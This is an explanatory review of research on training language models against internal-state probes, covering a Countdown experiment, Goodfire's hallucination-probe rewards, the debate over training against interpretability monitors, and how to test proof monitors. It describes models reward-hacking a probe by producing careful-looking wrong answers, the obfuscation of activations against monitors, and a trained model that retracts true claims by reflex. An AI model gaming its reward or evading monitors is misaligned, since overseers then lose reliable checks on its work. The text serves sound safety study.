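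Stopping early wouldn't have helped much. At step 20 the first run had gained one point over its start, and identifying that step as the time to stop required the verifier. The training also penalized drift from the starting model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy tried only one penalty strength.

### Goodhart's law in the solutions

The failing solutions look well organised. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the model from the second run wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy report that every solution from this run opens with a phrase about analysing the problem step by step.

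To measure the style, they counted seven kinds of marker in the working, such as "let me", "therefore", numbered steps and words like "verified". In the verifier-trained model, 15.1% of solutions had at least three kinds. After the second run, all solutions did. The number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32 in the verifier-trained model and at 0.03 after the second run.

Among solutions with three or more markers, about 67% were correct in the verifier-trained model, compared with 7.7% after training on the probe's score. The 67% can be calculated from the paper's figures. In the verifier-trained model, 60.7% of solutions were correct, and 12.5% of the wrong ones had three or more markers, so wrong solutions with that many markers made up 0.393 × 0.125 ≈ 4.9% of the total. Since 15.1% of all solutions had three or more markers, about 10.2% had them and were correct, and 10.2 /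 15.1 is about 67%.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Grounded Scaling* (2026) traces to a 1975 work by Goodhart: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The probe's score was a good measure of correctness among solutions the model wrote to satisfy the verifier, because whatever the probe had picked up tended to occur with right answers in those solutions. Nothing in the new reward preserved that correlation, and a small model could make a solution look careful more easily than it could get the arithmetic right.

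It's less certain that the probe responded to these markers. Solutions with fewer than three were right 59% of the time in the verifier-trained model, so having three or more raised the odds only modestly, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 must have relied mostly on something else. The comparison also uses the wrong starting point, because the second run began from the earlier model, for which there are no marker counts. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't try the simple check of adding the phrases to wrong solutions to see whether the score rises. They also didn't score the new solutions with the old model's hidden states. That test would matter for monitoring because it would distinguish earning the reward by writing different text from earning it by representing the same text differently. The latter would be a case of obfuscated activations.

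(They describe the first run as having learned to ramble, with many answers in a row, and treat this as another way to exploit the probe. But the probe reads a hidden state from before the first answer, so extra answers after that point can't have raised its score.)

The law applies beyond probes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models on deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. Training on one of the degraded verifiers lowered true reward in every repetition, and the drop was significant in most of them.

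*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a compact way to write down what happens. Let p be the share of outputs that an imperfect verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of outputs that are both accepted and correct is then

p(1 − q).

If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and q from 0.3 to 0.7, acceptance nearly doubles but p(1 − q) falls from 0.35 to 0.27. In simulations that began with q = 0.5, correctness fell from the start. With q = 0.3, it rose at first and then fell, much as it did in the two Countdown runs. The same work shows that one training record can fit several histories of correctness. Without the verifier's columns, the Countdown record would look like a success, because it would show only a score that climbs from below 0.5 to 0.99.

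### Did the reward make the probe's direction causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model's answers depend on the direction that the probe reads. If h is the hidden state at the end of the working, u the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and m the average length of the hidden states, they replaced h with

h + αmu

and let the model continue. This is called steering. They compared the result with a push of the same size in a random direction, since any push can disturb a model. After the first reward run they repeated the test and added a control. The control direction came from another correctness probe, trained on words such as "perfect" and "verified", and it was almost at right angles to the first (cosine 0.038). The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was than with a random push:

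| Strength α | Probe's direction, before | Probe's direction, after | Control direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 | +4.1 | −1.6 |
| 1 | +2.1 | +8.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −5.2 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the direction had no causal effect before the reward run and a partial effect afterwards, and that only the direction under optimization changed in this way. They call this change a "signature of Goodhart".

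These results are too weak to support that conclusion. Each test used about 100 partial solutions, so a difference of 8.3 points is about eight solutions, with a standard error of roughly 6 points. Most of the difference comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%. The push along the probe's direction raised it to 25.3%, only one or two solutions more than with no push. In the control run on the same model, accuracy without any push was 27.8% instead of 23.7%, a gap half as large as the supposed effect. At the highest strength, the random push gave higher accuracy than the push along the probe's direction.

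More studies have reported results similar to the one obtained before the reward run. Yuan and colleagues gained little from steering, and no method in *Decodable but Not Corrected* reliably improved the medical answers, although steering changed 38% to 56% of them. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering helped on some arithmetic problems and hurt on others, with no consistent gain.

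### Rewards that keep the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose designs in which the probe takes part in training but the verifier stays in charge. One multiplies the two scores:

reward = verifier × probe.

A wrong but readable answer now gets a reward of at most 0.1, whatever its probe score, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.8 gets 0.8. A right answer scored at 0.05 still gets less than a wrong one scored at 0.99, but such cases should be rare with a good probe. After 100 training steps from the earlier model, the first answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for ordinary verifier training on the same problems. The difference isn't significant when counting one solution per problem (p ≈ 0.18). The main result is that the collapse didn't occur.

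Among correct answers, this reward still favours those the probe scores higher. Training on it could therefore make the probe less accurate even if the model stays accurate. Anyone who wants to keep using the probe as a monitor would need to measure its AUROC again after training, and the report doesn't include that measurement.

A second design uses the probe as a filter. The model writes eight solutions, the four with the highest probe scores are kept, and the verifier rewards those. Accuracy was 59.8%, again no significant gain, and the average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as a habit of committing to an answer early. An average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of solutions contained no answer.

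The third design leaves the reward alone and changes the baseline, the quantity that RLOO subtracts from it:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the probe's scores for the other solutions) / (G − 1).

The four solutions from before have rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the probe scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The first solution's advantage is its reward minus the average score of the other three, or 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. Its own score of 0.9 isn't used, so the model can't gain by raising it.

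The general argument is short. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let b be a baseline that doesn't depend on y. The baseline's contribution to the average update is proportional to

b Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(1) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change, and on average the baseline pushes the model nowhere. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. A bad one adds noise but doesn't change the aim.

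Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but never ran the experiment. Their summary, that results get better the less the probe influences training, is therefore based on this untested design, one that failed and two that made no significant difference to accuracy.

They also argue that these designs become more important for tasks without a verifier, but it's hard to see how. If no program can tell right from wrong, the verifier's score has to be the same for every answer. Multiplying the probe's score by that constant leaves the probe as the only reward, which is the design that collapsed. In the baseline design, a constant reward, like the baseline itself, adds nothing to the average update, so the model learns nothing. Both designs are safe only because the verifier identifies the right answers. Selection and abstention don't need a verifier while they run, although choosing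 the threshold requires labels. Other researchers have used probe scores as rewards where no exact verifier exists, with other safeguards.

### What hidden states add when a verifier is present

A probe may add little when a verifier is already in place. In an informal experiment, an instruction-tuned version of the same half-billion-parameter model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The scoring program had a planted bug that made it also accept one particular wrong number, which the prompt displayed as an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the displayed number every time. A probe on its hidden states separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with the number in the prompt caught all the copied answers.

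The experimenter then tried to produce a cheat that only a probe could catch, by requiring at least four lines of working before an answer could count. Fake working in front of the copied number would have earned the full reward, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, and this model almost never wrote convincing fake working. It did the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment used one small model and single runs, so it doesn't show that larger models wouldn't fake their working. The Countdown failures were just as visible in the output, since anyone can work out that (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) isn't 25.

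Hidden states may be more useful for improving a model than for checking it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the model writes ten solutions and a verifier picks out the correct ones. The method then compares the last layer's hidden states just before the final answer and adds a term to the training loss:

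L = L_RL + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine between pairs of correct solutions).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. If the average cosine is 0.84, which is typical before the new term has any effect, the term adds 0.00016 to the loss. The term pulls the hidden states of correct solutions together, so that the model represents the same conclusion in the same way however it reached that conclusion. It acts directly on the hidden states and isn't part of the reward.

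Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 points over ordinary training, for models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. Some of the gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run and several of the benchmarks have only 30 to 45 questions. On the four benchmarks they used to compare variants of the loss, the method gained 7.9 points, but pushing all the hidden states apart, nearly the opposite intervention, also gained 3.5 and improved all four. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the states in almost any way. The method is also sensitive to the weight, and training diverged at ten times the chosen value.

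The method uses a verifier to determine which hidden states to group together. No classifier scores the solutions, so the model has no fixed score to game. Wang and colleagues also tested the only version that could run without a verifier, which groups the hidden states of all solutions to a problem, right or wrong. Its gain was 0.9 points, compared with 7.9 when the verifier was used.

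## Hallucination probes as rewards where no exact checker exists

No program can check a biography the way a verifier checks a Countdown answer. A language model writing about a historical figure may mix true statements with hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact, and someone has to look the claims up to tell them apart. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) trains Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to repair its own hallucinations, with probe scores as the main reward. The paper reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations, and training did not collapse as it did with the probe reward on Countdown.

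Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result because it sells interpretability work, which is research into what happens inside a model. It presents using interpretability to steer training as the future of AI development. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss this research and the company's business model in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

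### From a false claim to a reward

In one of Goodfire's examples, the model writes that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion. A localization probe reads the hidden states token by token and marks the text that makes the claim. A classification probe then scores that text, and a score of 0.7 or more flags it as a likely hallucination. The model next writes a short continuation, which often begins "actually, let me check that". It can maintain the claim, retract it by saying it doesn't know, or correct it. Here it changes the number to seven. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, score the result, and their scores supply the reward.

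Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, supplied the labels for all four probes and could search the web. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions. Gemini picked out some 5 million claims, checked each one twice, and labeled a claim true or false only if the two checks agreed. About 23% were false. Gemma then tried to correct or retract false claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. The reward probes learned to predict these grades from Gemma's hidden states.

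Once the probes exist, they are cheap to run. Goodfire estimates that 300 training steps cost $3,818 with the probes and would have cost $344,064 with Gemini as the grader, about 90 times as much. The estimate excludes the labels used to train the probes. At the price Goodfire assumes for Gemini's web searches ($35 per thousand), checking the claims and grading the repairs would cost something like $58,000. With that included, a single training run with Gemini would cost about six times as much as one with the probes. Labels can be much cheaper when they don't require web searches. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a frozen probe as a reward, for answers graded against a list of criteria, and reports spending about $2.43 on the 3,766 labels used to train it.

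The reward for a correction is the probe's probability that it fixed the error, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. For a retraction, it is

0.65 × (p − λ),

where p is the probe's probability that the retraction is right and the same limits apply to p − λ. The number λ starts at 0 and rises while retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs. At first, a retraction with p = 0.9 earns 0.585, more than a correction with p = 0.5. If λ reaches 0.3, the retraction earns only 0.39 and the correction becomes the better choice. Without this adjustment, the model could settle for admitting ignorance every time, which is easier than knowing the answer.

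The original Gemma also judges each repair's text. Unreadable repairs receive a small penalty, and vague ones receive no reward. Maintaining a claim that the probe flagged also receives no reward, even if the claim was true.

### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

The reward probes don't read the model in training. That model writes a repair, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the probes score the copy's hidden states. Let h₀(y) be the copy's hidden states for a text y, h(y) those of the model in training, and p the probe. The two possible rewards are

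frozen copy: p(h₀(y))

model in training: p(h(y)).

A reward that a probe reads from a frozen model is a fixed function of the text, so the model being trained can raise it by writing something different, but not by representing the same text differently. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) gives this reason for reading a frozen model in its experiments, which use a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. If the probe reads the model being trained, the reward can change even when the text doesn't. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown reward was closer to this kind, because they refreshed their copy of the model during training.

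Even with a frozen copy, the model can still write text that the copy misjudges. The bad Countdown solutions had visible errors, so a frozen copy might not have prevented that collapse. Goodfire defends against this with the text judges, the limits on the reward and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The number of labels probably helped too, since the hundreds of thousands of graded repairs used to train the probe included many kinds of bad ones.

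A probe with a good AUROC on unseen examples may still not be a useful reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* points out that such a probe can give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes. Reinforcement learning works from differences between scores, so the model would learn almost nothing.

### How much of the 58% needs the probe

The reduction has three parts, which appear most clearly as counts of false claims per answer on 999 test prompts:

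| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same answers, counting repaired claims as removed | 7.4 | a further 12.5% |

Only the first 10% comes from a change in what the model writes unaided. The other 48 points require running the probes while the model answers. The reward applied only to repairs, so the 10% is a welcome side effect on the rest of the model's writing.

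The largest part of the reduction comes from inserting repairs into the answer before the model continues. Correcting an early mistake prevents later claims from building on it, and having corrections in the context may also make the model more careful. Much of this reduction needs no training, since the original Gemma, with the same probes and its own untrained repairs, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. A useful control would insert repairs after randomly chosen claims, to separate the effect of the probe's choices from the general effect of repeatedly writing "let me check that".

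The last row depends on how we count a false claim that stays in the answer but is followed by a correction or retraction. Leaving the claim in is probably acceptable in a chat, but a mathematician wouldn't consider a proof repaired if it still asserted a false lemma and then advised the reader to double-check it.

The clearest evidence that training on the probes worked is the success rate of the repairs themselves. The table follows three training runs, with one repair per flagged claim and no repairs inserted into the answer. The percentages come from averaging Goodfire's full results:

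| Training step | False claims corrected | False claims retracted | True claims maintained after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 37% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 5% |
| 120 | 9.2% | 27.0% | 3% |
| 240 | 13.9% | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 0.1% |

By Gemini's grades, the share of flagged errors that the model handled properly rose from 17% to 52%. But the share had already reached 53% by step 60, almost entirely through retractions. The main change over the remaining 300 steps was that corrections replaced some retractions as the penalty λ took effect, and the model still corrected only about one flagged error in six.

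The last column shows how often the model maintained a true claim after a false alarm. The rate fell from more than a third at the start to almost zero after training, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. There is only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% already accounts for the harm. The reward treated every flag as correct, and the model learned to do the same. A prover trained this way would withdraw valid steps whenever the monitor wrongly flagged them.

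Goodfire found that a retraction derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the model retracted its claims about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, by writing that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

### One grader for training and testing

Gemini graded the final answers using web search, so the success rates don't depend on the probes' scores. This is an advantage over reporting only the training reward. But Gemini also produced the probes' training labels, through much the same procedure. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes learn to accept it, training reinforces it, and the final evaluation counts it as a success. Goodfire's staff checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should have exposed common mistakes but could easily have missed rare ones.

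General ability changed little. Gemini picked the trained model's answers in 508 of 999 comparisons, and most benchmark scores changed by at most a point, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The study partly tests whether hidden states add information beyond the text. Goodfire had the original Gemma write 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own written scores out of ten. The repairs selected by the probes succeeded about 34% of the time, compared with about 22% for those selected by Gemma's scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more. However, the probes had been trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's scoring had not, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, for the same reasons that applied to Subhnil and colleagues' baselines.

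### Do the probes still work after training?

Goodfire reports that the reward probes work as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's. In its test, the trained model wrote 32 repairs for each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose one. The chosen repair succeeded 55.3% of the time with the probes on the trained model and 55.5% with them on the copy.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe still works. A single repair from the trained model succeeds 52% of the time without any selection, so a probe that had stopped working might have scored only about three points lower. On the original model, the same kind of selection raised success from 17% to 31%, so a broken probe would have been much easier to detect there.

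The detection probes provide better evidence. They found 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, each time using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. When the answers included repairs, the share fell from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to spot. But training never rewarded the model for scoring low on these probes, so these results only show how the probes held up against the side effects of training. Those side effects can still matter, since *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of weights had inconsistent effects on linear hallucination probes and sometimes made detection worse.

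In Goodfire's experiment, 360 steps of training with the probes on a frozen copy of the model improved repairs and left a separate set of probes nearly as accurate as before. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, but the experiment can't establish this, because a change in the trained model's representations earned no reward. Goodfire also acknowledges that more optimization could change the outcome.

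### Filtering training text by what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a probe to filter a model's training text rather than to reward its outputs. The model first writes several answers about a person, a film or book plot, or a medical term. Another model splits these answers into single claims, and a linear probe scores each claim from the hidden state at its last token. The researchers discard low-scoring claims, merge the rest into a paragraph, and train the model on the result. They describe the filter as based on the model's internal beliefs, but the probe also needs outside labels, which came from MiniCheck, a small model that judges whether a Wikipedia article supports a claim.

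For comparison, other versions kept claims at random or used MiniCheck's verdicts directly. For Mistral-7B on biographies, the results were:

| Training text | Claims that are true | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, MiniCheck's choice | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
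| Own answers, probe's choice | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

About half of the improvement appears even when the claims are random, because training on short paragraphs teaches the model to write less. An answer went from about 19 true claims and 44 false ones to about 8 true and 2 or 3 false, and the model refused nearly a third of the requests.

In the last two rows, the probe's selection contained more errors than MiniCheck's, yet it produced a more accurate model. Its advantage ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points across all nine combinations of model and subject. This is probably because training a model on claims it doesn't recognise, even true ones, encourages it to make things up about unfamiliar subjects. The gains were generally largest for people and topics that rarely appear in training data, which fits this explanation.

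The probe is useful here partly because it favours claims already familiar to the model, but this is a drawback in a substitute proof checker. The study also found that claims accepted only by the probe tended to be less detailed than those accepted only by MiniCheck. A new proof is valuable for its unfamiliar steps, and a filter with these biases might discard them in favour of vague ones.

Models trained on one subject also became more accurate on the others. Mistral trained on plots reached 68.6% on biographies, but it also reached 67.9% when MiniCheck selected the plots instead, so most of this transfer didn't depend on the probe. The models carried over a habit of writing cautiously, and nobody applied the plot probe to biographies. MiniCheck also graded the final answers, and its grades match human labels on 83% of biographical claims.

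The probe made its selection once, before training, so the model had no chance to adapt to it. Disagreement about training on internal states starts with reinforcement learning, which repeats the selection at every step and so gives the model that chance.

### The case against training on internal states

Critics want to use interpretability tools only for auditing models, not for training them. In the discussion below *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post that defends such research, one critic explains why internal states deserve special protection. If training has optimized a model's behaviour, an auditor can still check its written reasoning and then its internal states. If training has optimized the reasoning and internal states too, a clean reading may mean only that the model has learned to produce clean readings, and the auditor has nothing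 else to check.

The same critic worries that a training method that degrades monitors could spread before anyone has measured the damage, because AI companies tend to use an effective method until someone shows that it does harm.

In some studies, models trained against internal monitors learned to obfuscate their activations, so the targeted behaviour persisted undetected. The monitor's design also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that some of its early probe designs failed as reinforcement learning went on and were replaced with a more robust one.

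### The case for it

The post replies that every form of training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers already train on behaviour, and the post argues that there is no principled reason to rule out training on internal states while the facts are still unknown. It also argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route to a better score. If a model can do well by learning the desired behaviour, the signal only has to be harder to corrupt than the behaviour is to learn. The signal has to be extremely robust only when corrupting it is the model's sole way to do well.

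Defenders add that when one probe fails, a different kind of probe or a newly trained one may still work, and researchers can hold some monitors out of training to check. The post's author also notes that older reward models, which scored chatbot answers during training, were essentially linear probes on a final hidden state, and that their use doesn't seem to have done serious harm to interpretability. This comparison proves little, because a reward model is normally a separate network, so the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its own hidden states.

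*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) puts more pressure on the probes than Goodfire did. Its training loss pushes the model's own hidden states towards the desired side of each probe's boundary, with no other signal for the behaviour. The researchers compared frozen probes with probes they kept updating during training. Updating the probes changed the model's behaviour and raised its score on MASK, a test of honesty, without making the model less useful. A new probe trained on the resulting model had about the same AUROC as one trained on the original model.

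That result contradicts one of the post's guesses. Its author expected that repeatedly retraining the probe would make the method more effective but also produce models that probes can't read. The method did become more effective, but probes could still read the models.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained models to write less toxic text and tested three ways of keeping detection accurate: training against several probes at once, holding some probes out of training, and training new probes afterwards. Using a variety of probes helped little in practice. Training new probes restored high accuracy, so the hidden states still contained information about toxicity, but the old probes no longer extracted it as well.

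So there is some support for the critics' prediction that optimization makes a monitor less reliable, at least for the probe in use. Their stronger fear that no later probe will work did not come true in these two studies. Neither study shows what would happen with as much training as large AI companies use.

### An easy behaviour and a hard one

The defenders' condition compares how hard it is for a model to behave honestly with how hard it is to fool the probe, and the experiments vary mainly in the second. A capable model can already retract a doubtful claim, answer honestly and avoid toxic language. Gemma learned to retract half of its flagged errors within 60 steps. When the desired behavior is that easy to learn, a moderately robust signal is enough.

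On Countdown, looking careful was easier than getting the arithmetic right, so the collapse is what the defenders' own argument predicts.

Proving theorems is far harder than Countdown arithmetic. Once a model reaches the limit of what it can prove, making an invalid proof look valid will often be easier than finding a valid one, and a probe would have to be very robust to remove that incentive. A reward for admitting gaps looks more promising. A model could earn it by writing "I can't justify this lemma", which is equivalent to a retraction and doesn't require the ability to prove the lemma. The reward would need a penalty like Goodfire's λ, or the model would soon admit gaps everywhere.

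### When nobody can count the errors

Each of these studies could tell a better model from a worse monitor because something other than the monitor supplied the truth. Without that, the two look alike. The number of errors a monitor catches is

errors caught = errors made × share detected.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 60 of them. After training, the monitor catches 20. It would catch 20 if the model now made about 33 errors and the monitor still caught 60% of them, or if the model still made 100 errors and the monitor caught only 20%.

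Goodfire could tell whether a drop in detections meant fewer false claims or weaker detection. Its detection probes caught 10.9 false claims per answer before training and 9.6 after. By Gemini's count, the model made 10% fewer false claims after training, and the share that the probes detected barely changed. Goodfire had no exact checker, but Gemini served as a slow and fallible one that was practical for labels and the final test, though not for every training step.

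Checking or replacing a held-out monitor after training still takes labelled examples. Where there are none, researchers can only compare monitors with each other. If two probes disagree, at least one is wrong, but two that agree may both have learned the same mistake from the same labels. For example, two probes trained on Gemini's grades would both miss the kinds of errors Gemini tends to miss.

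A web search can show when Babe Ruth won the World Series. The nearest equivalent for a new proof that nobody has formalized is a mathematician who reads it line by line. The mathematician may miss a subtle error, and a probe trained on that mathematician's verdicts may miss it too.

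## Testing a monitor on proofs that have not yet been checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it has not released. Some of the results also have proofs in Lean. To check the rest, a mathematician must read the argument or someone must formalize it. A monitor could score those manuscripts now, and later formalizations and corrections would show how often it was right.

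### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

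Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code at release. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the formalized share as about 42% of the main results, which would be 156 if each family had one main result. The two counts may use different units, so they don't establish that 29 more results were formalized in Lean between release and late November.

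The first errors came to light within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation.

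Together that makes 17 manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4%. It isn't an error rate, because some of the changes were minor and it's unclear how many manuscripts anyone had checked in full. Thezvi argues that OpenAI's own checking must be good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This is some evidence of good checking, but mathematicians can only find mistakes in papers they can follow, and many of these manuscripts are more than 100 pages long. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

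Independent confirmation is harder to find. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only the group's advice on how to release them.

### What outsiders can and can't run

People outside OpenAI can't read the hidden states of the model that wrote the manuscripts, so they can't find out whether those states showed anything unusual at the sign error, or whether a probe on that model would still work after further training. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, so outsiders also can't see most of the attempts the model abandoned.

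They can still give a manuscript to a model with public weights and apply a probe to that model's hidden states. But that model may be much weaker than the one that wrote the manuscript, and too weak to work out whether a lemma follows. Its training data should also end before 7 October, because later data may include reports of the withdrawals, and the probe could then detect the model's memory of them.

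OpenAI could run a better experiment. Its model, which wrote the published proofs, attempted about 4,000 problems, and its failed attempts presumably include many flawed proofs. The company hasn't said which problems those were. Sutherland wants it to publish them for the sake of open science, and they would also help calibrate a monitor.

### What 90% would mean for a thousand proofs

Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold flags 90% of flawed proofs (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of sound ones (its specificity). The number of errors left among the proofs it passes depends on how many there were to begin with:

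| Flawed proofs in 1,000 | Flawed but passed | Sound and passed | Flawed share of passed proofs | Sound share of flagged proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 882 | 0.2% | 84% |
| 100 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 10% |

Passing the monitor multiplies the odds that a proof is flawed by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

In the middle row, the odds fall from 1/9 (100 to 900) to 1/81. The same verdict from the same monitor is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.2% or 10%, depending on the row. Nobody knows which row applies to the unformalized manuscripts.

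Even a 1.2% error rate is high for mathematics, because proofs build on each other. If a new paper relies on 20 results from the passed group and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − (810/820)²⁰, or about 22%. The withdrawn manuscripts were a small example of this, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers.

A monitor that scores single steps has a further problem. Let f be the chance that it flags a sound step. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a sound proof of n steps is

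1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 100, the monitor would flag about 63% of sound proofs at least once. Lowering that to 10% requires an f of about 0.1%, or about 0.01% for 1,000-step proofs. Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier had a 37.1% false-alarm rate on arithmetic steps, and at that rate 99% of sound ten-step solutions would contain a false alarm.

False alarms probably aren't independent. A monitor may flag every step that uses a certain notation and flag nothing in other proofs, in which case fewer than 63% of sound proofs would have a flag. But the false alarms would then be concentrated in particular fields or styles, perhaps the newest ones. A user could ignore isolated flags and reject a proof only after several, but a single wrong step makes a proof invalid.

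### Freezing verdicts before formalization

Researchers could measure a monitor's sensitivity and specificity on real research proofs by recording its verdicts before anyone knows whether the proofs are correct. They would choose a set of unformalized manuscripts, note the exact version of each, run the monitor and publish its scores and threshold. As people formalize the proofs in Lean or find errors, the researchers would compare those results with the monitor's verdicts. This would prevent anyone from choosing the layer or threshold after seeing the answers, which happened in Noël's test on informal solutions. OpenAI's release suits this procedure because the company records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public.

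A later Lean proof is less clear evidence about the manuscript. In September, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

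DeDeo and Duede describe this tracking failure and give a usable criterion for ruling it out. Each informal step must map to one or more formal steps, and the map must preserve the dependencies between steps. Only proofs that meet this criterion should count as labels for the written argument.

Formalizers, whether people or programs, also correct errors while translating a proof into Lean. Suppose a monitor correctly flags an error in step 40 of a manuscript, but the formalizer replaces that step with a correct argument without noting the change. Lean accepts the result, and the monitor's flag is recorded as a false alarm. To prevent this, formalizers would have to list every change they make to the argument.

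The order in which people formalize proofs in Lean could also bias the results. Easy proofs, and those in fields with good Lean libraries, will tend to go first, so a monitor's early record may be a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones. A manuscript that nobody has formalized after two years isn't necessarily flawed. OpenAI, which produces many of these formalizations, may also find the errors before outsiders do. Researchers would need to know about every formalization attempt, including failed ones.

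The biggest practical limit is the number of independent errors. The three withdrawn manuscripts share one sign error, so a monitor that caught it would have one success to its name, not three. If a monitor catches all of n independent errors, the data rule out a sensitivity below s at the 95% level only if

sⁿ ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's sensitivity is at least 90%, the test must include at least 29 errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If it catches all ten errors in a smaller test, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

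Researchers could also run a smaller test on existing corrections. For each manuscript in which OpenAI repaired an invalid step, they would compare the monitor's scores for the old and new versions of the passage. This would test the monitor on real errors while keeping the author, subject and theorem nearly constant. Researchers would first have to remove the withdrawal notes and lists of changes from the text. Some of the fourteen revisions only tidied hypotheses or citations, so there may be few pairs to compare.

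### Planting errors

Researchers can avoid the shortage by planting errors. As with paired Lean proofs, they change one step of a proof they trust and compare the monitor's outputs on the original and altered versions.

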